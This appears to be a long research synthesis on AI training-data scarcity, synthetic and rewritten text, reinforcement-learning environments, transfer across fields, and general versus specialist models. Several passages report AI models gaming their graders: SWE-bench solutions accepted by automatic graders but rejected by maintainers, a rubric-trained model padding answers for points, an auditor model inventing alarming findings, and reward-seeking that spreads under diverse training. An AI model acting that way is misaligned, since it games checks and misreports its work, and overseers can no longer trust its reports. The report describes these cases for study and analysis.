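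Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse depends on replacing human text with model output. If developers add the synthetic text to the human text they already have, the original documents about the disease remain in the training data. Kim and colleagues object that the experiments behind this reply held neither compute nor data equal, but their own results support the reply. They had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. The fresh model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the human text alone. The first model was trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so the second must have learned the same material better.

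Using synthetic data deliberately therefore need not lead to collapse. But a developer could still replace human text by accident, as unlabeled AI writing fills more of the web. This is one reason companies pay for books printed before 2022. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, using only web pages archived before 2023 as their natural text.

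### Rewriting human text

Most successful synthetic data starts from a human document. The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page to improve it. This can make some of the text that quality filters reject usable. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train a model with only 1 billion parameters to do this. They rewarded it for improving the quality of the text and for preserving the original's meaning, structure and length. They then trained new models on equal parts of good human text and rephrased text.

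Average scores on 22 tests were 14.5% higher than with the human text alone for models with 400 million parameters, but only 3.7% higher for models with 2.8 billion. The smaller gain at the larger size is a reason not to extrapolate to the frontier, although it grew to 4.7% when Yu and Xiong trained the larger models for longer. Nearly two-thirds of the best rephrased text came from pages that the filter had rejected. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the method also works in German, where a model trained only on rephrased versions of poor web pages did about as well as models trained on better originals.

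The same two researchers, Yu and Xiong, later tried to get more out of text that is already good. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), they gave models a tenth of the text needed for compute-optimal training. Their system, SynPro, rephrases each document and turns it into other forms, such as questions with answers. When the model being trained stops improving, SynPro updates the rewriter to concentrate on material the model has not yet learned. In these experiments, the method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as simple repetition.

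At the two larger sizes, SynPro beat training on the same amount of fresh human text. With 2 billion parameters, its average score was 58.6%, against 57.8% for fresh text. This does not establish that rewritten text is better than new text. Yu and Xiong say the comparison is not like for like, and their rewriter started from a model that the Allen Institute had already trained on other data. The gains were also uneven. SynPro scored 47.3% against 41.7% on a test of common-sense questions, but fresh text was ahead by 56.5% to 53.9% on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the best continuation of a passage. Turning documents into questions and answers probably helps most on tests in the same format.

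A rewriter can also add explanations. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, had Qwen3-8B, an already trained model, write out an expert's reasoning about each document and attached it to the text. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the added reasoning and one without. The model with added reasoning reached the same performance with about a third of the tokens. In a second experiment, both models had only 10 billion tokens of original text. The model without added reasoning made four passes over it and leveled off, while the other kept improving.

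Some of these gains may come from knowledge that the rewriter, Qwen3-8B, picked up elsewhere, since it had learned from far more text than the models in the experiment. A small developer can benefit by using a rewriter that someone else trained, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no better model to use. Some evidence suggests that the rewriter's extra knowledge doesn't explain all of the gains. Separately, Wang and colleagues found that reasoning written by a model with 1.5 billion parameters was at least as useful, on most tests, as reasoning written by one with 7 billion.

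Roberts and colleagues tested the frontier developer's situation more directly. They trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of the original and rewritten text. For a 3-billion-parameter model, repeating the original text raised the loss after three passes. The mix beat the best result from human text alone at every model size they tried. A developer can therefore gain from rewriting even without a stronger model to do it, although a 3-billion-parameter model is again far smaller than frontier models.

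These gains would only postpone the shortage. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, the text needed for compute-optimal training will grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If SynPro's multiplier of 3.4 to 5.2 held for the largest models, public text would last another one and a half to two years. The 5.17-fold gain from weight decay and ensembles would also add about two years. A developer could combine the two, but both extract more from the same text, so the combined gain may well be smaller than their product.

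### Where generated text helps and where it does not

The gains from rewriting depend heavily on staying faithful to the source. When Yu and Xiong removed the faithfulness rewards from RePro, about four-fifths of the improvement disappeared. In the main SynPro experiment, the same change reduced the multiplier from 5.2 to 2.1. They also found that when the untrained rewriter turned documents into questions and answers, it gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 57% of cases. With the faithfulness reward, 96% of the outputs were faithful.

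Training on text generated without any source works much worse. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), small models wrote text without a prompt and then trained on it. A Qwen model improved for a while in mathematics and coding, but a Llama model did not improve in mathematics and became substantially worse at coding. The capabilities that improved seem to be ones the model had already acquired in pretraining.

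Some researchers begin training on artificial patterns that aren't language, such as nested brackets, which a computer can generate without limit. The evidence is mixed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that making several passes over 100 million tokens of real text beat every artificial dataset it tested. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of starting with artificial patterns persists in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and that it saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training at 3 billion parameters. But the benefit shrank when the later training data contained no web text. Artificial patterns may help a model learn faster from human writing, but they don't contain the facts found in that writing.

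A synthetic training set can start from a small amount of human writing. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic set that grew out of 50,000 Wikipedia articles and was enough to train a useful model with 600 million parameters. Generated text can also replace human text in particular roles. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced the books in a late stage of training with synthetic textbooks, and average performance rose by about one point. Nearly all of that gain came from arranging related sections into whole books, since the model did about one point worse when the same text was split into separate sections. In both cases, though, the models that generated the text had learned from far more human writing.

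Rewriting therefore helps some fields more than others. The reasoning that Wang and colleagues added raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 19.2% to 50.1%, but on yes-or-no reading questions only from 66.5% to 75.0%. Their model also did better in mathematics than Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 150 times as many tokens, but scored 46.7% against Llama's 57.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Explaining a mathematical step can teach a model how to take similar steps, whereas a model doesn't learn the symptoms of one disease from an explanation of a document about another.

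Roberts and colleagues found a similar divide with a rewriter that someone else had trained. As compute increased, the best share of rewritten text reached 100% for mathematics and code. For general web text, their formula projects that it levels off at 32%. This rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, so the difference may partly reflect its training data rather than the fields themselves.

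Mathematics and code have another advantage that does not depend on the rewriter. Verifiers exist for both, so a developer can let a model write freely and keep only the correct output, which can include solutions that no person has written down. In most other fields, the developer can only check the generated text against a human document and must discard anything the document does not support. A model can restate a clinical trial in many ways, but it can't find out how patients respond to an untested drug. A developer could therefore have plenty of new training data in mathematics and still depend on hospitals, courts or laboratories for new data in their fields.

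## Why new training data is tied to particular fields

Developers now make much of their new training data themselves by building training environments. A collection of web pages covers many subjects, but an environment contains tasks from one kind of work and a scoring method suited to that work. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. They attribute 18 months of the company's progress to later training, mainly reinforcement learning. If new data arrives one field at a time, models might become narrower too, and several writers argue that this is already happening.

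### How developers build an environment

An environment needs a task, the tools to carry it out and a way to score the result. To train a model to order meals, for example, a developer can use a copy of a delivery website, an instruction to buy a certain dish and a program that checks the final order. The model clicks and types on the website and receives a reward if the order is right.

Developers can build coding environments almost automatically from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss their software. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks, was built. Its makers started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and kept those that fixed a well-described problem, came with tests and had the project's approval. They used a language model to work out how to install each program, then ran the tests before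 and after the original fix. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed afterward and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty pull requests. Developers can make more tasks by having a model add bugs to working programs and keeping the bugs that break a test.

Fields without such tests need more human work. Developers hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through contracting firms to design tasks, write solutions and decide how to score answers. The score often comes from a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. *CoCA* (2026) used rubrics to train models in medicine and science. Scores improved in both, but in medicine the answers also became much longer than those from an older rubric method, so the model may partly have learned to collect points by including more material. In science,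 the answers got shorter in the second half of training while the scores kept rising, so longer answers can't explain all of the improvement.

### What environments cost

Kourabi and Patel report that a copied website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Five hundred would cost about $10 million, which is little for a company of that size, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

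Training on a task can cost as much as making it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* considers a model that makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. One training run then costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a financial interest in persuading developers that good ones are worth paying for. But Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 essay from an AI safety organization, gives a similar range of $10 to $1,000 in compute for a hard software task. It also concludes that a developer could reasonably spend about as much on making a task as on training with it.

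According to Kourabi and Patel, more than 35 companies now sell environments, and most of them have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, cites a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

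### Why code and mathematics came first

Code and mathematics are easy to check, and they also had unusually good data. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* counts 28 million public code repositories and 500 million accepted pull requests a year. These repositories keep earlier versions and discussions as well as finished programs, so a model can learn how programmers got from a problem to a solution. Mathematics is also mostly text, and Alibaba gathered up to a trillion tokens of it, some synthetic, for Qwen2.5-Math.

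Scientific papers, by contrast, mostly report final results. They rarely record how researchers designed an experiment, what went wrong or how colleagues argued about the measurements. Checking a claim may also require a new experiment, which takes much longer than running a program.

Developers also chose to invest in code, partly because they hope AI systems will speed up AI research. The order in which skills improved therefore reflects the companies' priorities as well as the difficulty of each field. Those priorities are broadening. Barber and Denain describe rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, and Kourabi and Patel report rising spending on photography, music and design.

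### The argument that progress is becoming narrow

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 to start a company that sells training datasets. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he thinks language models generalize poorly and existing data barely covers most economically valuable skills. Much work depends on context that is hard to turn into a scored task. Even when developers can watch an expert do a job well, they may not know whether another approach would have worked. Ho says even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds at only about 30% of complex bioinformatics analyses. He expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years.

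Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, reports Ho's view that capabilities have advanced fastest where results are easy to check and have hardly improved elsewhere. Ho has a financial interest in this argument, since his company sells the kind of data he considers scarce.

Large developers could still afford what he predicts. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. If another field needed as many tasks and each cost $10,000 to make, the total would be about $250 million, and $100 billion would pay for 400 such fields. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Developers could therefore buy data for many fields, provided that experts can turn the work into tasks.

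Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, argues that AI models are becoming more specialized. According to The Decoder, he sees continuing progress in programming and complex mathematics while language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He attributes this to reinforcement learning, which has clear rewards and complete data in code but not in many other areas. He thinks early models seemed to generalize only because they were trained on a broad range of text. Hunt is only about 40% confident and accepts that technical advances could prove him wrong, for instance if developers combine specialized models into something more general.

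The Allen Institute's open model Olmo fits part of Hunt's description. Between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.1 Think, its mathematics score nearly doubled while its factual recall declined. But Hunt is describing a single model with uneven skills, which users can still ask about everything and testers can still examine as one model. Developers would prefer separate models only if training in one field damaged the others badly enough to outweigh the advantages of keeping them together, which is a much stronger claim than Hunt's.

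### Reed's argument about practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that AI systems doing AI research in an isolated data center would get better at their own tests without getting much better at real work, so they would not quickly become superhuman in every field.

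Reed begins by claiming that it is impossible to get good at most things without practice. He notes that models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam yet lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize's account of how it makes training environments, in which an engineer spends a week correcting one failure observed in a leading model. These examples are good evidence that models improve at what they practice. But skills can transfer, so the examples don't show that every field needs its own practice. When Muennighoff and colleagues added program code to a model's training text, its scores on two natural-language tasks rose sharply. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* shares Reed's view and reports no notable signs of generalization, but it also describes how GPT-3 learned somewhat novel tasks from a handful of examples, which looks like modest generalization.

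Reed argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need for practice. People have written a great deal about most kinds of work but left few records of themselves doing it. A model can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion because it has learned what good advice looks like, which is different from knowing how to win. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the exception because the text is the work itself.

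He admits this is partly a guess. It is most convincing for work that leaves little written trace, such as negotiation. For office work, companies can pay experts to create the missing records, and some companies already have them. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google, which owns Docs, Sheets and Drive, can see how hundreds of millions of people use its products, but they expect internal politics to delay its use of that information for training.

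More efficient learning methods can help a great deal in fields that have some relevant data. For instance, the ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained on mathematical text beat standard training with a small fraction of the data. Reed argues that better methods would not solve the problem because a model can't learn from data that doesn't exist, which is true of fields with no relevant data at all. But data from other fields may also be relevant, since a model can transfer what it learns from a field with many records to a similar one with none.

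Reed argues that simulation can't supply the missing practice because developers who never see real success can't tell whether a simulated task rewards the right thing. He also notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees were very worried about models that game their graders.

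An experiment at Anthropic partly solved this problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviors, a task that takes judgment. With the first two scoring methods, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they added targets that had no hidden behaviors so that false alarms would lower the auditor's score. The small model ended with a score of 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement carried over to harder targets in a different software setup. But Rosu and Wang knew what a good auditor should find because they had planted the hidden behaviors themselves, and a developer can't know in advance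 what a model should find when it investigates a disease whose cause is unknown.

Reed's other objection to simulation is that some answers depend on choices people haven't made yet. Nobody can calculate in advance which product customers will prefer, because their preferences become visible only when they buy something. He takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and calls it the more speculative of his two reasons. It seems right for sales, politics and much of management, but it has little bearing on proofs or chip design, and laboratory biology depends more on experiments than on markets.

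Reed concludes that in most fields outside coding, the necessary training data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies that recreate parts of the economy themselves. This conclusion is too strong for fields where experts can write and score realistic tasks, but plausible where success depends on how other people react. Relying on such data would slow AI progress and strengthen whoever holds the data, but it would not require separate models. Reed suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI might take over one industry after another, and either company could do so with a single model that learns from each industry in turn.

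### How much carries over between fields

Ho, Hunt and Reed all assume that training in one field does little for the others. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers some experimental evidence about when reinforcement learning carries over. In its experiments, small models in a puzzle world had to learn to switch to a new action after their own attempts failed. If too few groups of attempts could be expected to contain a success with the new action, training only strengthened existing habits. Above a threshold, the models learned the action and applied it across the different rules of the puzzle. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance.

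If larger models behave similarly, a model can fail to improve in a field because it almost never succeeds at the field's tasks, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. Adding a few easier tasks or worked examples might then help a lot. But the puzzles were artificial, and the fitted formula did not predict results for new model sizes.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect varied training to produce general behavior. If a developer divides training equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one can earn rewards in a hundredth of the attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can earn them in all. Researchers may soon be able to test such arguments empirically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework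 for the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

The strategy that wins out in training may not be a useful skill, though. One strategy that works everywhere is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score and does that. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. A model trained on a hundred kinds of office work might therefore learn to please graders in all of them without learning anything that helps in a new profession.

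Character traits can also spread beyond the fields where a model learned them. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning to teach traits such as truthfulness. After 100 training steps on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, the traits improved in fields left out of the training, and the model became harder to corrupt with requests to play a harmful character. Results on other models were much weaker, possibly because the synthetic training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve. Truthfulness means much the same thing in every field, so it should transfer more easily than knowledge of tax law.

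None of these experiments measured whether training in mathematics or code makes a model better at law or medicine. Broad tests show that general models have become useful in many professions, but they don't show why. OpenAI's GDPval contains more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, written with experts who had 14 years of experience on average. Experts, rather than an automatic check, compare a model's work with a human professional's. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that GPT-5.2 tied or won about 71% of these comparisons. They noted that the test favors unusually specific digital tasks, and real jobs may be harder. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

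Epoch AI's capabilities index likewise puts all models on one scale, which is useful only to the extent that scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Such a correlation is weak evidence of transfer, because a developer that buys training environments for twenty fields can raise scores in all twenty even if training in one field doesn't help in the others. Redwood Research makes the related point that progress can look smooth overall even though it consists of many separate, hard-won improvements.

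### Field-specific data in a general model

Even if transfer turns out to be weak, a model can learn from field-specific data and remain general. Kourabi and Patel report, for example, that OpenAI buys separate data for parallel programs in computer use, mathematics and code, and the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI then combines the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, which they say improves performance in all areas. DeepSeek did something similar with V4, training separate experts and distilling them into one model.

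People who stress the limits of general models often accept this combination. The letter *large language models are general but not that general*, published by DeepLearning.AI, says that improving a model's knowledge is more piecemeal than most people appreciate, but that these models are still more general than earlier technology. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI system can be extremely useful without being general, but recommends self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its raw data, for acquiring generic knowledge.

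So even if Ho, Hunt and Reed are right that progress now comes one field at a time, developers could still combine the gains in one model.

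## One general model or many narrow ones

A developer with data for a hundred fields can train one model on all of it or train a hundred narrower models. The better choice depends on how much text each approach needs, whether training a single model on many fields makes it worse at some of them, and how much the models cost to run.

### What the same compute buys

Eric Drexler has argued since 2019 that general intelligence will take the form of many coordinated AI services. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he argues for narrow models on the grounds that smaller models take much less compute to train. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model a tenth as large trains on a tenth of the text, so it needs a hundredth of the compute. The compute for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each.

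The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't account for the training text. This table shows the first case at 20 tokens per parameter, along with a plan in which each specialist trains on a separate share of the general model's text.

| Plan | Tokens per model | Unique text needed | Total FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general model | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 1.895 |
| 100 specialists with separate text | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 1.994 |
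| 100 specialists dividing 10 trillion tokens | 0.1 trillion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 2.106 |

The losses come from the Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants. They don't reflect that a narrow field may be easier to predict, so the text requirements are the more reliable part of the comparison. For the same compute, the specialists need ten times as much text as the general model. Their 100 trillion tokens would be about all the usable unique text on the public web, under Epoch AI's mid-range assumptions. The text would also have to be spread evenly over the fields. Each field would need a trillion tokens, or about ten million books, which is more than exist on a subject like cardiology.

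Scarcity therefore counts against specialists trained from scratch much more than against adapted models, and Drexler himself notes that fine-tuning avoids some of the disadvantages of specialization. A hundred adaptations the size of Doll and colleagues' German medical adaptation would need less than a trillion tokens of specialist text in total. Training one 50-billion-parameter model and adapting it a hundred times would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute budget in the table. (Doll and colleagues' models were much smaller, and larger ones might need more specialist text.) The developer could then use most of the remaining compute to train a better shared model.

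Drexler adds that small models are 10 to 100 times cheaper to run and that together they can hold 10 to 100 times as much information. Mixture-of-experts models have weakened this argument. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about as many parameters per token as one of Drexler's specialists, but it has more than 30 times that many in total for storing information. It still needs far more memory than a small model, which matters to a firm that wants to run it on its own machines.

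### When to split a shared model

*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) tests how long to train one shared model before splitting it into specialists. The researchers, from Apple, sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by subject, trained one model on all of it, then made 16 copies and continued training each on one group. Specialists with 1.3 billion parameters that skipped the shared phase did much worse than a single model trained on all the text. Specialists that split off at the best time answered questions 1.5 to 2% better than a single model of the same size.

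Larger models did best with a longer shared training phase before splitting. At equal compute, the best shared phase used 47% of all training tokens for models with 1.3 billion parameters and about 63% for models with 2.7 billion.

The 16 larger specialists also beat a single model with 6.7 billion parameters by 0.6%, for the same training compute. But each specialist was smaller, so the same compute covered more text, about 350 billion tokens compared with 140 billion. A developer with plenty of text might accept this, but one short of text would have to repeat some of it, which would probably reduce the 0.6% advantage.

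Research on multilingual models supports the same conclusion, if we treat each language as a field. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found that continuing to train a shared multilingual model in one language works better than starting from scratch when the training budget is below 144 billion tokens. Starting from scratch works better above 283 billion, and between those two figures the better choice depends on the language. So a developer would have reason to build a separate model from scratch when a field has abundant text, rather than when text is scarce.

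### The business case and the reply to it

Drexler's argument is about computing costs. The 2025 essay *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)* makes a commercial argument for many models that each do one job. It describes a business in which AI researchers and experts in a field build a set of scored tasks and train an existing language model on them until it does the job well.

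The essay argues that investors should prefer this business because the method has already worked on dozens of benchmarks, while gains from general reasoning carry over to other fields only to a limited extent. A specialized model should also be simpler and so cheaper to run. Private data is hard to copy, so a firm with its own dataset for a task can have the best model for it, and competitors would have to repeat the firm's trial and error. The essay also argues that narrow models would be safer, which is a separate question.

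A commenter replied that none of this requires separate models. Large language models show little negative transfer, meaning that training on one task rarely makes them worse at another. When a model does seem to get worse at a task, it is usually because the developer spent its effort elsewhere. If so, a general model trained on the same field data would do the task as well as a specialized one and be better at everything else. The teams that collect the data could sell it to the large AI companies or join them. Those companies can afford it, given that the computing hardware for a single one-gigawatt system cost about $30 billion in 2026.

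The essay conceded that large companies would dominate programming, but argued that there was still room for specialists in work that depends on unwritten knowledge. Self-driving cars, for instance, took more than a decade of collecting data and adjusting algorithms. And if a general model filled in a company's own forms correctly 90% of the time, raising that to 99% would be worth paying for.

Private data gives its owner an advantage only if the owner can use it well, and a firm that adapts someone else's model can add its data only after pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares fine-tuning alone with also mixing a small share of the specialized data into pretraining. Including the data in pretraining consistently produced better models, even when it was repeated about 33 times. A hospital with valuable records may therefore get more from them by arranging for a developer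 to include them in pretraining than by adapting an open model itself.

### Does size remove the interference?

The commenter's reply depends on negative transfer being rare in large models. An early sign came from speech recognition. OpenAI's *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compared models trained only on English speech with models trained on many languages and tasks. Among small models, the English-only ones did better for the same amount of training on English. In the largest experiments, the multilingual models did better. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) reports a similar reversal between two sizes of the language model T5, averaged across a set of language-understanding tasks.

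Longpre and colleagues measured the effect over 774 training runs. Adding languages to a model raises the loss on each one, but this penalty shrinks as the model grows. Training on one language can also improve performance on others, so each language needs less text. To cover four times as many languages without doing worse on any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text, whereas four separate models would need four times as much text. Pooling the languages saves 32% of the text and about 4% of the training compute, although the larger model costs more to run. Pooling does not help every language, and Urdu and Pashto showed significant negative transfer with all the other languages studied.

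Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation for the effect of size. In their simplified setting, a model has room for a limited number of features, which are patterns that help it solve its tasks. The value of a feature in training is

value = how often its task occurs × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

A model with room for 100 features ends up with the 100 most valuable, so a small model fills up with features for common tasks. It learns something when it trains on a rare task, but the next batches of common tasks overwrite what it learned. A larger model has enough room to master the common tasks. After that, common tasks hardly change its parameters, so what it learns about rare tasks can accumulate.

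Huang and colleagues then added new tasks at controlled frequencies to the pretraining of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. This suggests that a developer can teach a model a neglected field by making the model bigger or by making the field more common in the training data. Specialization is the extreme form of the second approach. Narrow training is therefore most useful for small models.

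Making a model larger doesn't always stop joint training from hurting performance. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) describes a pair of tasks on which joint training did worse than separate training at every width tested, from 32 to 2,048 units. The widest model scored 19.7 with joint training and 43.6 with separate training. These networks analyzed graphs, such as social networks, so the result may not apply to language models.

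### Interference in reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on size comes from models trained to predict or transcribe. Reinforcement learning could behave differently, and it matters more if new training data comes mainly from environments. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate expert models in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. They compared these experts with single models trained on all five fields at once and with single models distilled from the experts.

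| Test and model size | Separate experts | One model, mixed training | One model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests, 4 billion | 63.9 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Average of eight tests, 8 billion | 53.8 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| Following instructions (IFBench), 4 billion | 49.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| Following instructions (IFBench), 8 billion | 42.8 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2026), 8 billion | 39.9 | 47.2 | 41.0 |

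On average, one model did about as well as five, but the differences in individual fields were large. Mixed training raised mathematics scores by more than seven points at the larger size and lowered instruction-following scores by up to nine. Wu and colleagues found that mathematics, science and code reinforce one another, while the other two fields have little in common with them. This fits the theory in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) that related tasks can share a model's capacity but weakly related ones must compete for it. Comparing the two sizes doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the smaller model is a newer version and does better on most benchmarks.

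Other experiments with 4-billion-parameter models gave conflicting results on how serious the interference is. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference: mixed training on five fields matched separate training followed by merging and took 58.3% of the GPU hours. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that a model trained on four fields together did clearly worse than separate models in mathematics, chat and following instructions. Different data and training settings could explain the conflict, and all of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models.

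Developers can avoid much of the problem by distilling separate experts into one model. DeepSeek used this method for V4, with more than ten experts, in place of its earlier mixed stage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes related methods in MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model, and calls each specialist "neither balanced nor deployable alone".

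In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a single model that combined six specialists kept 97.0% of their average improvement and outperformed one of them. The best earlier method kept 79.8%. All six specialists started from the same model and had the same architecture, so the result doesn't show that a developer could combine unrelated models from different firms as easily.

### When a narrow model is cheaper to run

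Even if a general model is just as good, a firm may prefer a small specialist because it costs less per task. The specialist pays for itself after n tasks, where

n = F / (g − s)

F is the cost of adapting the model, g is the cost of a task on the general model, and s is its cost on the specialist. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training one expert took between 1,141 and 6,404 GPU hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $2,300 to $12,800, so data, staff and testing would probably make up most of F. Suppose F is $200,000, g is 12 cents and s is 2 cents. The firm then breaks even after 2 million tasks.

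The number of tasks needed to break even is sensitive to the assumptions. If the price of the general model halves, the firm needs 5 million tasks. If the specialist instead makes one extra mistake per hundred tasks and each mistake costs $5 to fix, it needs 4 million. A better general model may also soon make the specialist obsolete. To recover its costs within six months in the original example, the firm needs about 11,000 tasks a day.

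Distilling a general model into a small one can lower the cost of adaptation. The essay on reinforcement learning as a service suggests distillation for cases where the general model performs better but costs too much to run. The small model depends on the general one for its training data, so a market of such specialized models would still need someone to build general ones.

A firm can use both kinds of model with a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. Seto and colleagues' router converts the beginning of a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the specialist whose training texts were closest to those numbers on average. A firm could also send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a general model. If the small model handles 80% of the tasks in the example above, the average cost falls from 12 cents to 4.

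But some requests span more than one field. Another commenter on the essay imagined one robot trained as a plumber and another as an electrician, neither of which can fix a tap that gives people electric shocks. Keeping many models ready also takes memory, and when Seto and colleagues used only two of their 16 specialists for each test, accuracy fell by up to three points.

DeepSeek has moved some work from a small, separate model into its main one. Chatbots often use a small model for minor jobs, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search, but that model has to process the conversation again from the beginning. In V4, the main model does these jobs itself and reuses the processing it has already done. This shortens the wait for users, and DeepSeek doesn't have to maintain a second model.

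### Narrow settings and diverse teams

A general model may do better in a narrow setting, even without retraining. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) built General AgentBench, a set of 496 long tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They tested ten models twice, first with only the tools for the task's field and then with the tools for all fields. Most models scored 10 to 30% lower with all the tools. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by only 7%.

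This is evidence for narrowing the setting, since the parameters were the same in both tests. A company could get much of the benefit by giving a general model only the tools it needs. But limiting tools can also hurt performance, because some models searched better when they could use tools from other fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.2 to 23.1 on one search test. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope better with many tools.

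Another argument for many models concerns diversity rather than cost. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that scientific breakthroughs usually come from diverse groups, and that AI systems should be organized the same way. Varied groups explore more ideas, are slower to settle on a wrong one, and can have some members take risks while others check the evidence. Singer and Garzino Demo don't count mixture-of-experts models as groups, because developers train all the experts together toward one goal, which leaves them with the same blind spots.

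They draw mainly on mathematical models and the history of science, so it is uncertain how much AI teams would gain. Their argument also requires models that make different mistakes, and such models need not be narrow. Two of their three sources of variety, random sampling and different instructions, work with copies of a single model. The third, different training data or architecture, could come from several general models built by competing developers. Kim and colleagues' ensembles suggest that a developer can get some of the benefit of variety without dividing scarce data.

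### Weak demand for custom training

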